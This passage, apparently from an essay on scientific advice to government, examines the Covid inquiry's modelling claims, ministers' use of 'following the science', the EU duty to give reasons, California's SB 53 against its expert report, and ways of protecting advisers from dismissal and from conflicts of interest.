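The 48% comes from a model built at Imperial College London, which the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson presented in evidence. Researchers fitted the model to the actual epidemic, then reran it with the government's measures on earlier dates. The inquiry obtained the 23,000 by subtracting the model's estimate from the actual number of deaths. Together, the two figures imply about 48,000 deaths in the first wave. A week can matter this much because infections grow exponentially. If they double every week, stopping their growth a week earlier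 halves the number of people infected when growth stops.

In February 2026 Britain's statistics regulator, the Office for Statistics Regulation, wrote to the inquiry about two faults in how it had presented this estimate (*Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*). The executive summary stated that modelling "has established" that deaths "would have been reduced" by 48%, which is too certain for a model that rests on assumptions. It also misdescribed what the model had compared. Ferguson confirmed to the regulator that his team had modelled both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March as starting a week earlier. The estimate therefore assumes that voluntary measures began on 9 March and lockdown on 16 March. Moving only the lockdown would presumably have saved fewer lives.

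The regulator did not question Hallett's conclusion that the lockdown came too late. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was "too definitive" and pointed out that the full report said only that an earlier lockdown "could have" prevented these deaths. He did not think the second point changed anything, because the Imperial team's paper had not made clear which measures it moved. He added that the finding on timing rested on all the evidence, not one model.

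An inquiry into how governments handled scientific advice lost a caveat while shortening its own report, much as headline writers did with the AI Security Institute's letter. The main text used "could have", the executive summary used "would have", and the summary for the public used "modelling shows".

Other critics reject the estimate altogether. Heneghan and Jefferson argue that the inquiry presented speculative modelling as historical fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. That criticism is fair of the executive summary but not of the main text. An article in UnHerd (2025) cites a review of many studies, which found that lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by just over 3% on average, and another study that found no benefit from acting earlier. If these findings are right, a 48% reduction from acting one week earlier is not credible.

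An average over many countries doesn't show how much difference a particular week made in England, where infections were rising steeply. But the studies do raise a real difficulty: people also protect themselves without being ordered to. The regulator's correction makes this more important, because part of the estimated saving comes from voluntary measures. The fairest reading is that acting a week earlier on everything would probably have saved many thousands of lives, and that 23,000 is one model's estimate of how many.

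### "Following the science"

Meanwhile, ministers kept telling the public they were following the science. By Hallett's count, some version of the phrase came up at 15 of the 30 government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020.

The phrase was true for part of March, in the sense that ministers were doing roughly what their scientists advised. Jason Leitch, the Scottish government's national clinical director, still defends it on these grounds. Arlene Foster, then first minister of Northern Ireland, called it "something of a comfort blanket for society", and such comfort had some value in a frightening month.

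Scientific evidence alone cannot settle how many deaths justify closing schools. During the Covid-19 pandemic, SAGE, the UK government's scientific advisory group, assessed the danger and the likely effects of restrictions, and ministers weighed these against jobs, education, liberty and what the police could enforce. When ministers said they were "following the science", they hid their own part in the decision. The phrase also suggested that scientists agreed and that their view would not change, so when the policy changed, people could not tell whether the evidence or the government's priorities had changed.

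The press conferences added to the impression that scientists were in charge. Angela McLean, who co-chaired the modelling group, observed that scientists stood beside the politicians while nobody represented the other kinds of evidence. The government also published SAGE's papers from the spring but never its economic advice, although economic considerations strongly influenced the decision to relax the rules in England that summer.

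Alex Thomas, an expert witness on government, told the inquiry that ministers used the phrase as a "shield" for unpopular decisions. Vallance thought people had wanted "to sort of slightly hide behind this at times". Johnson says he realised on 28 February, after talking to Whitty, that many of the choices were moral and political and that only elected politicians could make them, but his government went on using the phrase for weeks. Many people who disliked the rules blamed the scientists, and Hallett thinks the phrase may have contributed to the abuse that some scientists received.

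Governments can easily do better than claiming to follow the science. Mark Drakeford, the Welsh first minister, tried to say that his government was "informed by" the science, the wording Hallett prefers. On 23 April 2020 Nicola Sturgeon, the Scottish first minister, told the public that the science would never be exact, so her government would also have to make judgements. Saying this prepares people for a decision that departs from the advice, which a government that claims to follow the science has no good way to explain.

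### September 2020

By September 2020 the advisers' position had changed more than the prime minister's. On 21 September SAGE warned that infections might be doubling as fast as every seven days. The *SAGE 58 minutes* (2020) list a "circuit-breaker", a short lockdown to bring infections back down, among the measures for ministers to consider. *Circuit breakers* (2020), by the University of Warwick COVID Modelling Team, examined a two-week version over the October school holiday, and SAGE considered the paper on 24 September.

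A circuit-breaker delays an epidemic. Suppose infections double every two weeks when people mix and halve every two weeks in a lockdown. After a two-week lockdown, the country has half as many infections as at the start, instead of twice as many. Infections then take four weeks to grow to that doubled level, so the lockdown delays the epidemic by four weeks. If infections doubled every seven days, as SAGE feared, the same lockdown would delay the epidemic by only three weeks, although it would prevent more infections. In both cases the epidemic resumes afterwards unless the government uses the delay to, for example, improve testing.

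Johnson did not order the break. England already had the "rule of six" limit on gatherings, which SAGE had warned was unlikely to be effective. On 12 October he announced three tiers of regional restrictions, arguing that they would spare the country another national lockdown. That evening the government published SAGE's minutes from three weeks earlier, revealing what the scientists had proposed. At the end of October Johnson announced a second national lockdown, which began on 5 November. Hallett concludes that a break in late September or early October could have made the lockdown shorter and less severe, and might conceivably have avoided it.

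Johnson had respectable reasons to hesitate. SAGE's own evidence paper described the evidence on the effects and harms of such measures as weak. On 20 September he had also met scientists who disagreed with SAGE, including Heneghan. Hallett quotes an October note in which Johnson asked what the government would gain by "smashing up the economy" when nobody knew how often it would have to be done again. That was a good question, given the arithmetic above.

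In the same October note, Johnson asked for "some SERIOUS economic analysis", but his government never answered the question. A Treasury briefing for the chancellor, Rishi Sunak, called the economic effects of a circuit-breaker "catastrophic" and advised him to "push back strongly", but it did not estimate the effects of doing without one. Clare Lombardelli, the Treasury's chief economic adviser, told the inquiry that nobody could model this reliably, because there was no way to know how people would behave as infections rose. She may have been right, but the uncertainty affected both options, and the briefing described the economic harm of only one.

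It is also unclear whether he understood the advice he was rejecting. In July Vallance had written in his diary that the prime minister struggled with the whole concept of doubling times and "just couldn't get it". The case for acting early depends on that concept. Hallett accepts that ministers do not always have to follow scientific advice, but says the reasons for rejecting it, and the implications, "must be clearly understood" (quoted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry*, 2025).

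Other parts of the UK offer a rough comparison. Wales was advised on 5 October that it needed further restrictions and began a two-week "firebreak" on 23 October. Northern Ireland's advisers wanted six weeks of restrictions, and its politicians agreed on four, starting on 16 October. Neither avoided a bad winter. Hallett blames the Welsh result partly on acting late and partly on relaxing the rules too quickly, so following the advice on a circuit-breaker did not guarantee success. In Scotland, quick and strict local measures kept cases growing more slowly without a nationwide lockdown that autumn. Johnson could therefore have been right that regional restrictions might work, even if the ones he chose were too weak and too late.

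Weeks after turning down a shorter lockdown, ministers justified the November lockdown partly with draft worst-case scenarios. The public took these for forecasts, and when deaths did not reach those levels, newspapers and some politicians blamed the modellers.

### The duty to give reasons

No British law required Johnson to explain in writing why he had departed from SAGE's advice. Since a court case about chicken and pig feed, the European Union has had to give written reasons when it departs from scientific advice.

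Farmers mixed small doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin into feed to make animals grow faster. It belongs to the same family as some medicines that doctors give when others have failed. The worry was that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to the whole family and pass the resistance to bacteria in people. Denmark banned virginiamycin in January 1998 and sent its evidence to the European Commission, which consulted its scientific committee on animal nutrition. In July the committee concluded that the Danish evidence did not justify the ban and that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. In December the Council, where ministers from the member states meet, banned it throughout the EU anyway, along with three other antibiotics. Pfizer, its only manufacturer, sued.

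The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld the ban in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* in September 2002. The judges held that ministers are not bound by a scientific committee's opinion. They reasoned that the committee has scientific legitimacy but no democratic legitimacy or political responsibility, and that scientific legitimacy alone is not a sufficient basis for exercising public power.

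But the judges required an EU institution that disregards the opinion to give specific reasons for its own findings, compared with those in the opinion, and to explain why it is not following the opinion. The scientific level of its reasoning must also be "at least commensurate" with the opinion's. It can meet this standard by asking the committee for a further opinion, or by relying on other documents that have at least as much evidential weight. It may also adopt only part of the opinion. In the Pfizer case the ministers had used the committee's analysis of how resistance might spread, together with reports from international and national health bodies, and the court found that sufficient.

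Ministers may act on a danger that scientists have not fully proved, but not on a purely hypothetical one. The available data must adequately support the claim that the danger exists.

The requirement forces a government to answer the specific claims it rejects. "We have considered the advice carefully" would not satisfy it, and neither would the Treasury's use of the word "catastrophic". If ministers had had this duty in September 2020, they would have had to compare imposing a circuit-breaker with not imposing one, and either produce the analysis Johnson was asking for or admit they were guessing.

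The test works less well for a principal who accepts the science but weighs it differently than for one who disputes it. The committee and the ministers looked at much the same evidence on virginiamycin. Much of their disagreement was about how much evidence is enough to justify banning a useful product, which is partly a value judgement. A rule that demands scientific reasons may tempt ministers to present such a judgement as a scientific one, which would again hide the political choice from the public. It would be better to require principals to say whether they dispute a finding or accept it but value something else more. If they dispute it, they should offer evidence as good as the advisers'. Otherwise, they should name what they value more.

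British climate law comes closer to this. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, a government that sets an emissions limit different from the one its independent advisers recommended must publish its reasons. These may be economic or social, and the duty applies without anyone having to sue.

### California's report and California's law

The best documented example of advice on AI becoming law comes from California. In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that covered the largest AI models. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. It would also have required them to be able to shut their models down and to hire outside auditors every year.

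Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it covered models according to their cost and size, regardless of how risky their use was. He wrote that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

That September he also asked three experts for a report on suitable guardrails: the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, who heads Berkeley's computing college. Their advice came too late to influence the decision. The choice of advisers also invited suspicion, since Li had published an article against SB 1047 in August. But the group sent its draft to critics on both sides, including Yoshua Bengio, who had supported the bill, and Arvind Narayanan, who doubts that anyone can estimate catastrophic risks from AI. It also collected public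 comments, and the final version describes the criticisms and the resulting changes.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) draws much of its argument from history. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful while publicly stressing doubt. Scientists at ExxonMobil modelled global warming quite accurately while the company called such projections speculative. The report concludes that AI developers know most about the dangers of their models and have reasons to keep quiet, so the state should make them disclose what they know and let outsiders check it.

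Wiener then rewrote a smaller bill, SB 53, to include much of this, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The table compares the report's main proposals with the law as signed. The last column gives any reason stated in the law or in Newsom's announcement.

| Proposal in the expert report | What SB 53 does | Result | Reason given for the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
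| Publish safety and security practices | Developers of the largest models with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it | Entered the law | – |
| Publish information on testing before release | The same companies must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk for each new model, and may cut trade secrets | Entered the law | – |
| Protect whistleblowers | Protects mainly employees whose job is to deal with the most serious safety incidents | Weakened | None |
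| Report harmful events after release | Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in danger. The reports are confidential | Weakened | Publishing reports could endanger the public or hamper the response |
| Have third parties evaluate models | Large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but need not use any | Weakened | None |
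| Set thresholds that can adapt | Fixes the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2027 a state department recommends updates each year, which the legislature may ignore | Weakened | Models from smaller companies may need a further law later |
| Protect outside researchers from legal action | Nothing | Left out | None |
| Disclose where training data come from | Nothing (a separate law of 2024 requires a summary) | Left out | None |
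| Disclose the effects of models in use | Nothing beyond the incident reports | Left out | None |

Two of the nine proposals entered the law more or less whole, four entered in a weaker form and three were left out. Other readers might sort one or two differently, because the experts chose mild wording. They called whistleblower protection and outside evaluation "key instruments" and wrote that careful policies "can enhance" transparency. They also declined to argue for or against any bill. This kept them out of politics, but it also made their advice hard to contradict, and Newsom could present almost any transparency law as consistent with it.

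Outside evaluation is the most important of the weakened items. Bommasani and colleagues are unusually firm that transparency alone is insufficient and that independent verification is "necessary to validate industry claims". A version of SB 53 from the summer of 2025 would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but the legislature deleted this requirement in September, shortly before the final vote. There are decent arguments for the deletion, since few firms are competent to audit an advanced model and there is no agreement on what an audit should cover. Neither the law nor Newsom's announcement includes these arguments. Newsom said only that the law struck a balance between protecting communities and letting the industry thrive.

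The threshold shows why written reasons are useful. Newsom's main stated objection to SB 1047, which he vetoed, was that it focused on the largest models. That objection applies at least as strongly to SB 53, which he signed, because it uses the same measure of computing power and applies most of its duties only to companies that also have high revenue. SB 53 requires companies to disclose information but does not forbid them to release a model, and this difference probably mattered more. It would have been a good reason to veto one bill and sign the other, and if he had given it in 2024, people could have argued about it directly.

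California's constitution requires any law that limits public access to government information to state which interest it protects and why that interest needs protection. The legislature therefore explained why incident reports would be confidential, but it dropped the audits without explanation.

California's changes were legitimate in one respect, because the bill, its amendments and the report were all public, so anyone could make the comparison above. They fell short in the other because the state did not explain most of them, though no rule required it to.

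### What a decision record should contain

A *decision record* is a short document in which a decision-maker writes down the advice, the decision and the reasons for it. The Cabinet Office now lists the failure to turn scientific advice into policy "in a transparent, methodical way" among the failures of the pandemic. A record of a page or two per decision would help with this, even in an emergency.

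- The advisers' main finding in their own words, including the likelihood, their confidence and the caveat. If they disagreed, the record should say how.
- The decision, the date and the name of the person who made it. "The government decided" makes it hard to ask anyone about it later.
- Whether the principal accepts the finding. A principal who disputes it should cite the evidence, which should be as good as the advisers'.
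- What else counted, such as cost, law, public opinion or a promise to voters, and the source of the advice on each. This is what "following the science" left out.
- The alternatives, including doing nothing, with the same kind of estimate for each. The Treasury's briefing failed here.
- The parts of the advice that the decision leaves out, with a reason for each, as in the California table.
- What would change the decision, and when the principal will look at it again.

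The invented finding about hospitals and cyberattacks in an earlier example might have led to this record.

> The advisers estimate a 15% chance that this model will contribute to an attack that closes a major hospital within two years (range 10–20%, low confidence; two of the ten advisers say 35%). I accept the estimate. I am allowing the release because hospitals are using the model to find weaknesses in their own networks, and their security staff expect this to prevent more attacks than the model enables. Their evidence is a trial at six hospitals, which the advisers consider too small to settle the question. A six-month delay would have allowed a larger trial, but I rejected it because two similar models are already on sale. I have not adopted the advice to limit access to registered users, because the company cannot yet check identities abroad. I will reverse this decision if the advisers'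 estimate rises above 25% at the review in September, or if the model contributes to an attack on any hospital before then.

The minister's reasons are written down so that others can dispute them, and almost every sentence is open to dispute. The registration argument, for instance, looks weak because the company could check identities at home first. If an attack does close a hospital, the record will show that the minister knew about the risk and took it for a stated reason.

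The principal should write the record when making the decision, because people later remember having been surer or more doubtful than they were, depending on how things turned out. The advisers should get a copy, even if the public has to wait for one, so that they can correct any misreading of their finding while there is still time to change the decision. James Rubin, who chaired SAGE's behavioural group, told the inquiry that the group's advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole", and his co-chair Lucy Yardley said it was largely guesswork which decisions the advice had affected.

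## Protecting the people who advise

A decision record shows what a principal did with the advice, but not what the advisers left out for fear of losing their posts. Ministers appoint most advisory committees, set their budgets and decide whom to reappoint, and the members know this when they write their advice.

One dismissal can make the remaining advisers less blunt, as an invented example shows. Suppose each of 20 committee members values the post at 50 units and the chance to give a blunt warning at 5. While they think bluntness carries a 1% risk of dismissal, the expected loss is 0.5 units, so they all speak plainly. Then the minister dismisses one member for bluntness, and the others raise their estimate of the risk to 20%. The expected loss is now 10 units, so the remaining 19 soften their drafts without the minister editing them.

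Real advisers are less calculating, and many professors don't need a committee seat. When a colleague is dismissed, some resign and some speak up more than before.

### The dismissal of David Nutt

In 2009 David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist, chaired Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, which ministers must consult before they change a drug's legal class. The council had advised moving ecstasy from class A, the most serious, to class B, and leaving cannabis in class C. The government rejected both recommendations.

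Early that year Nutt published an article comparing the dangers of ecstasy with those of horse riding. The home secretary, Jacqui Smith, telephoned him and made him apologise, according to Times Higher Education's *Chief scientist takes a stand*. John Beddington, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to her in protest, but told MPs he regretted not supporting Nutt at the time. In July a committee of MPs warned that her criticism could deter experts from serving as advisers (UK Parliament, *Committee publish report on science and engineering policy*, 2009).

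Smith's successor, Alan Johnson, dismissed Nutt on 30 October. Nutt had argued in a lecture that smoking cannabis created only a "relatively small risk" of psychotic illness (Corbyn, 2009, *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary*), and newspapers had reported it. Johnson told the Commons that a chair's role was "to advise rather than criticise Government policy". He complained that Nutt had started a debate in the national media without warning the Home Office. He did not object to the council's work, and said the Home Office had accepted 31 of its 34 recommendations on the two drugs (The Independent, *I lost confidence in drugs adviser, says Johnson*). The rejected recommendations included the best-known one, on the class of cannabis.

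There was a case for Johnson's position. The Conservative opposition supported him, and the think tank Civitas could not see how the dismissal suppressed free speech or why it should deter experts (Civitas, *Was Alan Johnson Right to Call for Professor Nutt's Resignation?*, 2009). A minister may find it hard to speak frankly to a chair who might criticise the policy in the press that week. But Nutt had given the lecture as an academic, as Lord Rea pointed out in *Science in Parliament* (2010), and its subject was how harmful drugs are, a question of risk assessment.

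The neuroscientist Colin Blakemore told the Science Media Centre that he worried the dismissal would discourage other experts from helping the government. Seven more members of the council resigned that autumn, according to the Home Office (2010).

The council re-formed under an interim chair, and in March 2010 it recommended a ban on mephedrone, a stimulant that shops were selling legally. The government banned the drug within weeks. One member, Eric Carlin, resigned and said that pressure from politicians and the media had influenced the recommendation. The episode seemed to fit critics' predictions that the council would become compliant. But in 2013 the council advised against banning khat, a stimulant leaf, and in 2023 it advised against putting nitrous oxide under the main drugs law. The government publicly overrode it both times. One dismissal did not silence the council permanently,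 perhaps because most members had careers elsewhere.

Nutt set up an independent committee with some of those who had resigned. In 2010 *The Lancet* published its ranking of 20 drugs by overall harm, which put alcohol first, ahead of heroin. The committee could say what it liked, but ministers had no duty to consult it.

### Rules for the next disagreement

A week after the dismissal, a group of scientists proposed that disagreeing with government policy should never be grounds for dismissing an adviser. The government's own draft, published in December, asked ministers and advisers to "work together to reach a shared position". Rea objected that seeking a shared position had delayed action on BSE. Beddington told MPs that the phrase was not "remotely appropriate" (News & Views, *UK Government's Principles for Independent Scientific Advice Further Scrutinised*, 2010), and the government removed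 it.

The final *Principles of scientific advice to government* (2010) allow independent advisers to publish their research, speak to the media and explain their advice in public, even when it conflicts with policy. Ministers should give public reasons for departing from advice, and should normally meet the committee's chair before rejecting it. Nutt thought the new rules would have allowed the comments that led to his dismissal, and asked the government to confirm this (Science Media Centre, *David Nutt comments on ‘Principles on scientific advice to Government’*).

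The rules do not say when a minister may dismiss an adviser. The Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Principles on the treatment of independent scientific advice provided to government* (CaSE, 2009) had proposed that the government state how and why an adviser could be dismissed, and that ministers consult the chief scientific adviser first. The government adopted neither proposal. It also kept a clause against undermining "mutual trust", so a home secretary could still dismiss the chair of an advisory committee on the ground that trust had been lost.

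In 2011 the Home Office and the drugs council agreed on more detailed terms in the *Working Protocol between the Home Secretary and the Advisory Council*. Ministers must write to the council with their reasons before they publicly reject a key recommendation. In return, the chair must tell ministers about any substantive drugs matter before speaking about it in public. This requirement addresses Johnson's complaint about the lack of warning but doesn't let ministers veto what the chair says.

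The 2010 rules also exclude employed advisers and civil servants, who are subject to other codes of conduct. The rules therefore do not cover the staff of the AI Security Institute, although it is now Britain's main source of advice on AI risk.

### Two American dismissals in 2025

Johnson removed one chair. In 2025 the Trump administration removed the entire membership of two bodies.

On 28 April nearly 400 contributors to the next National Climate Assessment, the report Congress requires on how climate change affects the country, received an email releasing them from their roles. The email said this was because officials were evaluating the report's scope under the Global Change Research Act of 1990 (The Japan Times, 2025). The White House did not answer questions about why that required dismissing the contributors, who were volunteers (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025). The email said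 there might be future opportunities to contribute, according to Eos' *U.S. National Climate Assessment Likely Dead After Contract Canceled* (2025).

The administration has not yet published a new assessment. In July 2026 it revived the office responsible for the assessment and put Matthew Wielicki in charge. Wielicki, a former University of Alabama geochemist, often criticises climate science on social media and had been asking there for ideas about what to include (Waldman, 2026, *The administration has a new climate change office*). On 25 August the administration proposed amending the 2023 assessment, which it had already taken offline. The amendment concerns scenarios in which emissions keep rising steeply all century, and the public had until 9 September to comment (Climate.us, *Climate experts respond to the government’s plan*, 2026).

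There is a scientific argument for the change. Earlier in 2026, UN scientists called a worst-case scenario implausible (SEJ, *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report*, 2026), and lowering an estimate because of new evidence is not softening it. But an even-handed update would also look for new evidence that the outlook is worse, and the proposal deals only with the scenarios that look too alarming. Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila (2026) argue in *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study* that the proposal would weaken the assessment's role in federal planning. Some of the dismissed authors kept working together and published their first paper from outside government in October (SEJ, *After Trump Scraps Key Climate Report, Scientists Plow Ahead Anyway*, 2026).

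The other body was the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, whose outside experts advise the CDC on who should receive which vaccines. On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members. He said the committee was plagued by conflicts of interest and had become a rubber stamp for vaccines. His department said that without the dismissals, the administration could not have appointed a majority until 2028.

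The conflicts had been real, but they had become less common. Kanter and colleagues reported in *JAMA* that August that the share of members declaring one had fallen from 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. The argument about a majority was stronger, because the previous administration had appointed all 17 members and an elected government has some claim to choose its own advisers.

Kennedy named eight replacements two days later, several of them known critics of Covid vaccines or of vaccination policy. At their first meeting they voted against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative. CDC staff had prepared a paper that found no link between thimerosal and developmental disorders, but it disappeared from the meeting's web page. A new member, Robert Malone, said that Kennedy's office had not authorised it. In December an enlarged committee voted 8–3 to stop recommending that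 every baby get a hepatitis B vaccine at birth, and the CDC adopted the change.

Susan Monarez, whom the administration had dismissed as CDC director in August, testified that Kennedy had told her to commit in advance to approving the committee's recommendations. Kennedy denied it. In March 2026 federal judge Brian Murphy suspended the votes and most of the new appointments while a lawsuit by medical organisations continued.

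In Nutt's case, the worry was that the remaining members would become afraid. Here no members remained, and the administration could get different advice by choosing different people. Fear is more of a concern among scientists on other committees and agency staff, who saw what had happened.

### Asking scientists whether they hold back

Researchers can't count what advisers leave out, so they ask scientists whether they hold back. The best-known survey comes from the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada, a union for federal scientists. In June 2013 the polling firm Environics invited 15,398 members to take an online survey, and 4,069 (26%) responded. The union published the results as *The Big Chill*.

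- 90% did not feel that they could speak freely to the media about their work.
- 86% did not think that they could tell the public or the media about a departmental decision that might harm health, safety or the environment without censure or retaliation.
- 37% said that managers or public relations staff had stopped them from answering a question from the public or the media in the previous five years.
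- 24% said that somebody had directly asked them to leave out or alter information for non-scientific reasons.

The first two answers concern what people expected to happen, and the last two concern what had happened to them. The large gap between expectation and experience fits the argument that a few incidents can make many people cautious.

The union gave a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points, but that figure assumes that the people who replied were a random sample. People with a grievance have more reason to reply, while frightened people may not trust a promise of anonymity, so the bias could run in either direction. About 980 respondents said that somebody had asked them to change information. That is 6% of everyone invited, which is the most cautious estimate because it assumes that nobody who didn't reply had been asked. If all of them had been asked, the figure would be 80%,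 and we can't tell from the survey alone where in that range the true figure lies. Even so, 980 such requests would be far too many to blame on a few bad managers.

Comparisons over time are more informative. Justin Trudeau's government, elected in 2015, told federal scientists that they could speak to the media, and their union later got that right written into their contracts. When the union repeated its survey in 2017, about 3,000 people replied, and the share who felt unable to speak freely had fallen to 53%, from 90% in the earlier survey. Respondents selected themselves in both years, so the fall probably reflects a real change. But more than half still felt unable to speak freely, even though the government had told them they could.

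American surveys have the same weakness. In 2018 the Union of Concerned Scientists and a survey centre at Iowa State University sent a survey to more than 63,000 scientists at 16 federal agencies, and about 4,200 (7%) replied. Roughly 630 said somebody had asked them to leave the phrase "climate change" out of their work, and roughly 700 said they had avoided the phrase or the subject without being told to. Those 700 responses are direct evidence of anticipatory softening, but they come from about 1% of the scientists invited, and the Union of Concerned Scientists campaigns against political interference in science.

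The Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, did somewhat better when it surveyed the agency's staff in 2018, getting 4,320 replies, a response rate of 23.5%. Of those who felt able to judge, 56% were satisfied with how the agency applied its scientific integrity policy, but 59% were dissatisfied with its culture of scientific integrity. An inspector general has less to gain than a union from a bad result, so the 59% figure deserves attention. A survey of AI testers would be easier to do well, because there are only a few hundred of them, so a researcher could follow up with everyone who didn't reply.

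### Losing staff to industry

The American AI institute lost people in its first two years. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. That month Axios reported that its parent body, NIST, was preparing to dismiss around 500 probationary staff, recent recruits who do not yet have full protection against dismissal. NIST eventually dismissed about 70. It is unclear how many of them worked on AI, but almost everyone at a new institute is a recent recruit, so the threat covered most of its staff. The institute's leadership has been unstable since then.

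Low government pay makes these advisers hard to replace. In 2025 the ordinary US federal pay scale was capped at about $195,000 a year, and the British institute offered its senior researchers up to about £145,000. Anthropic was then advertising research posts at $300,000 or more, not counting shares. Governments can still recruit people who want to do public service or to see every company's models, but may not keep them for long.

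An adviser who expects to move to industry has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Kelly joined Anthropic in 2025, a few months after her institute had tested one of its models. There is no sign that the prospect of a job there affected the tests, and her knowledge of government was an obvious reason to hire her. But testers know that the companies they test are their likely next employers, so they may soften a finding for a company as well as for a minister.

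Banning moves between government and AI companies would make it harder for governments to recruit the people best able to test advanced models. They have often worked at the companies that build those models, and fewer would join a government that barred them from going back.

### Matt Clifford's two posts

Britain had a public argument about such a conflict in September 2026. Matt Clifford had advised the prime minister on AI, written the government's AI action plan and helped build the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk research. At the start of the month he joined Anthropic to run its relations with governments outside North America, and said he would keep chairing ARIA.

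On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, calling this "a clear conflict of interest" (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what assessment the government had made, and how it would stop commercially valuable information from passing between the two jobs. She also asked whether a conflict could ever be too serious for *recusal* to resolve, where recusal means that a person stays out of decisions related to their interest.

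Clifford announced his resignation three days later. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that the business department had reviewed and approved the arrangement, on condition that he step back from any ARIA business where a conflict could arise. ARIA also held a commercial licence with Anthropic, so he would have chaired a customer of his employer. Nobody accused him of doing anything improper. The minister asked him to stay until 6 November, under safeguards much like those MPs had found inadequate, while the department looked for a successor.

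Recusal would have dealt with the conflict of interest over the licence. It would have worked less well for a chair's general influence, such as over how much an agency spends on AI or which dangers it takes seriously, because those choices affect an AI company even when they aren't specifically about it. ARIA funds research rather than advising on risk, but the same problem would be worse on a panel that assesses AI models.

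Liam Byrne's business committee asked the department to publish its assessments and to say whether it would review the rules on moves between senior public roles and technology companies (House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*, 2026). If the department had published the assessment when it approved the arrangement, MPs could have objected before Clifford started.

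### Whistleblowers inside government

California's SB 53 and most other recent proposals on AI whistleblowers concern company staff. A government tester who sees a superior bury a finding has to rely on general employment law.

In the United States, the Whistleblower Protection Act covers federal employees who reveal what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law, gross mismanagement or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Since 2012 it has also covered revealing censorship of research or technical information, if the censorship would lead to such a danger or breach. Most staff at the American testing centre should qualify.

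The Act does not protect employees who give classified information to the press, so as AI testing becomes classified, a worried tester will have to go to an inspector general or to Congress. It also does not cover staff of the National Security Agency, who have separate and weaker rules. The officials who enforce such protections can themselves be dismissed. In early 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the head of the office that investigates reprisals against whistleblowers, and a member of the board that hears whistleblowers' appeals. By law the president could remove the board member only for cause, but in May the Supreme Court let the dismissal stand while the case continued.

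British law protects workers who disclose information that they reasonably believe shows, among other things, that someone's health or safety is "likely to be endangered". It does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, as it may be under the Official Secrets Act, and it sets stricter conditions for disclosures to the press. Unpaid committee members probably do not count as "workers". The EU's AI Act extends European whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, but a minister who softens a risk assessment may not have breached it.

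These laws also fit uncertain risks badly. In 2004 a British appeal tribunal read "likely" as more probable than not. Someone who leaked a suppressed finding of a 15% chance that a model would help shut down a major hospital might fail that test, although the finding would be worth knowing. They could argue instead that their superiors had deliberately concealed a danger, but the danger would still have to be likely. A law written for AI advice could protect disclosures about distortion, so that a whistleblower would only have to show that a superior had changed or withheld the advisers' finding.

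### What each protection costs

Protecting advisers from ministers also protects bad advisers, and makes it harder for voters to change the advice by changing the government.

| Protection | What it helps to prevent | What it costs in accountability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed, overlapping terms | A minister replacing the whole committee after an unwelcome report | A new government works for years with its predecessor's choices |
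| Dismissal only for cause | Dismissal for an unwelcome finding | An adviser who is poor at the job but has broken no rule stays, and somebody unelected may decide what counts as cause |
| The right to speak to the press | A minister misquoting the advice without contradiction | Advisers can campaign with the authority of their office, and ministers may confide in them less |
| Declared interests and recusal | Hidden loyalties | Declaring an interest does not remove it, and strict rules exclude people who know the companies best |

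Fixed terms give members less protection if a minister can renew them. Under the British *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021), sponsoring bodies set minimum and maximum terms, and members should not expect automatic reappointment. That brings in new people, but a member who hopes for a second term still has something to lose by being blunt. A longer, non-renewable term removes that reason to hold back. If members served six years and a third of the seats fell vacant every two, a new government could also appoint a majority within four years. Six years is a long time in AI, though, so a committee would need to bring in temporary members for new subjects.

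Rules that protect expertise can also cause problems. The law once required six of the drugs council's 26 members to come from specified professions. A vacancy in any of those six seats left the council improperly constituted, as happened for the first few weeks of 2010. The council supported removing the requirement (ACMD, 2010), but the UK Drug Policy Commission objected in its *Statement on proposals about the role and membership of the ACMD* that nothing would then oblige ministers to appoint scientists.

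The easiest protection to adopt would build on a 2009 proposal by the Campaign for Science and Engineering that ministers consult the chief scientific adviser before dismissing an adviser. The minister would keep the power to dismiss but would also have to publish the reasons, as ministers who depart from advice are already expected to do under the 2010 rules. This might not have saved Nutt, since Johnson did explain himself to the Commons, but it would have obliged the officials who released 400 climate authors by email to say what the authors had done wrong.

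Government testers could be required to take a paid gap of perhaps six months before joining an AI company they have tested. This would cost the public a salary, but it would protect the findings better than a declaration of interests. An unpaid gap would mostly deter people from taking the government job.

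## Choosing an institution for AI risk advice

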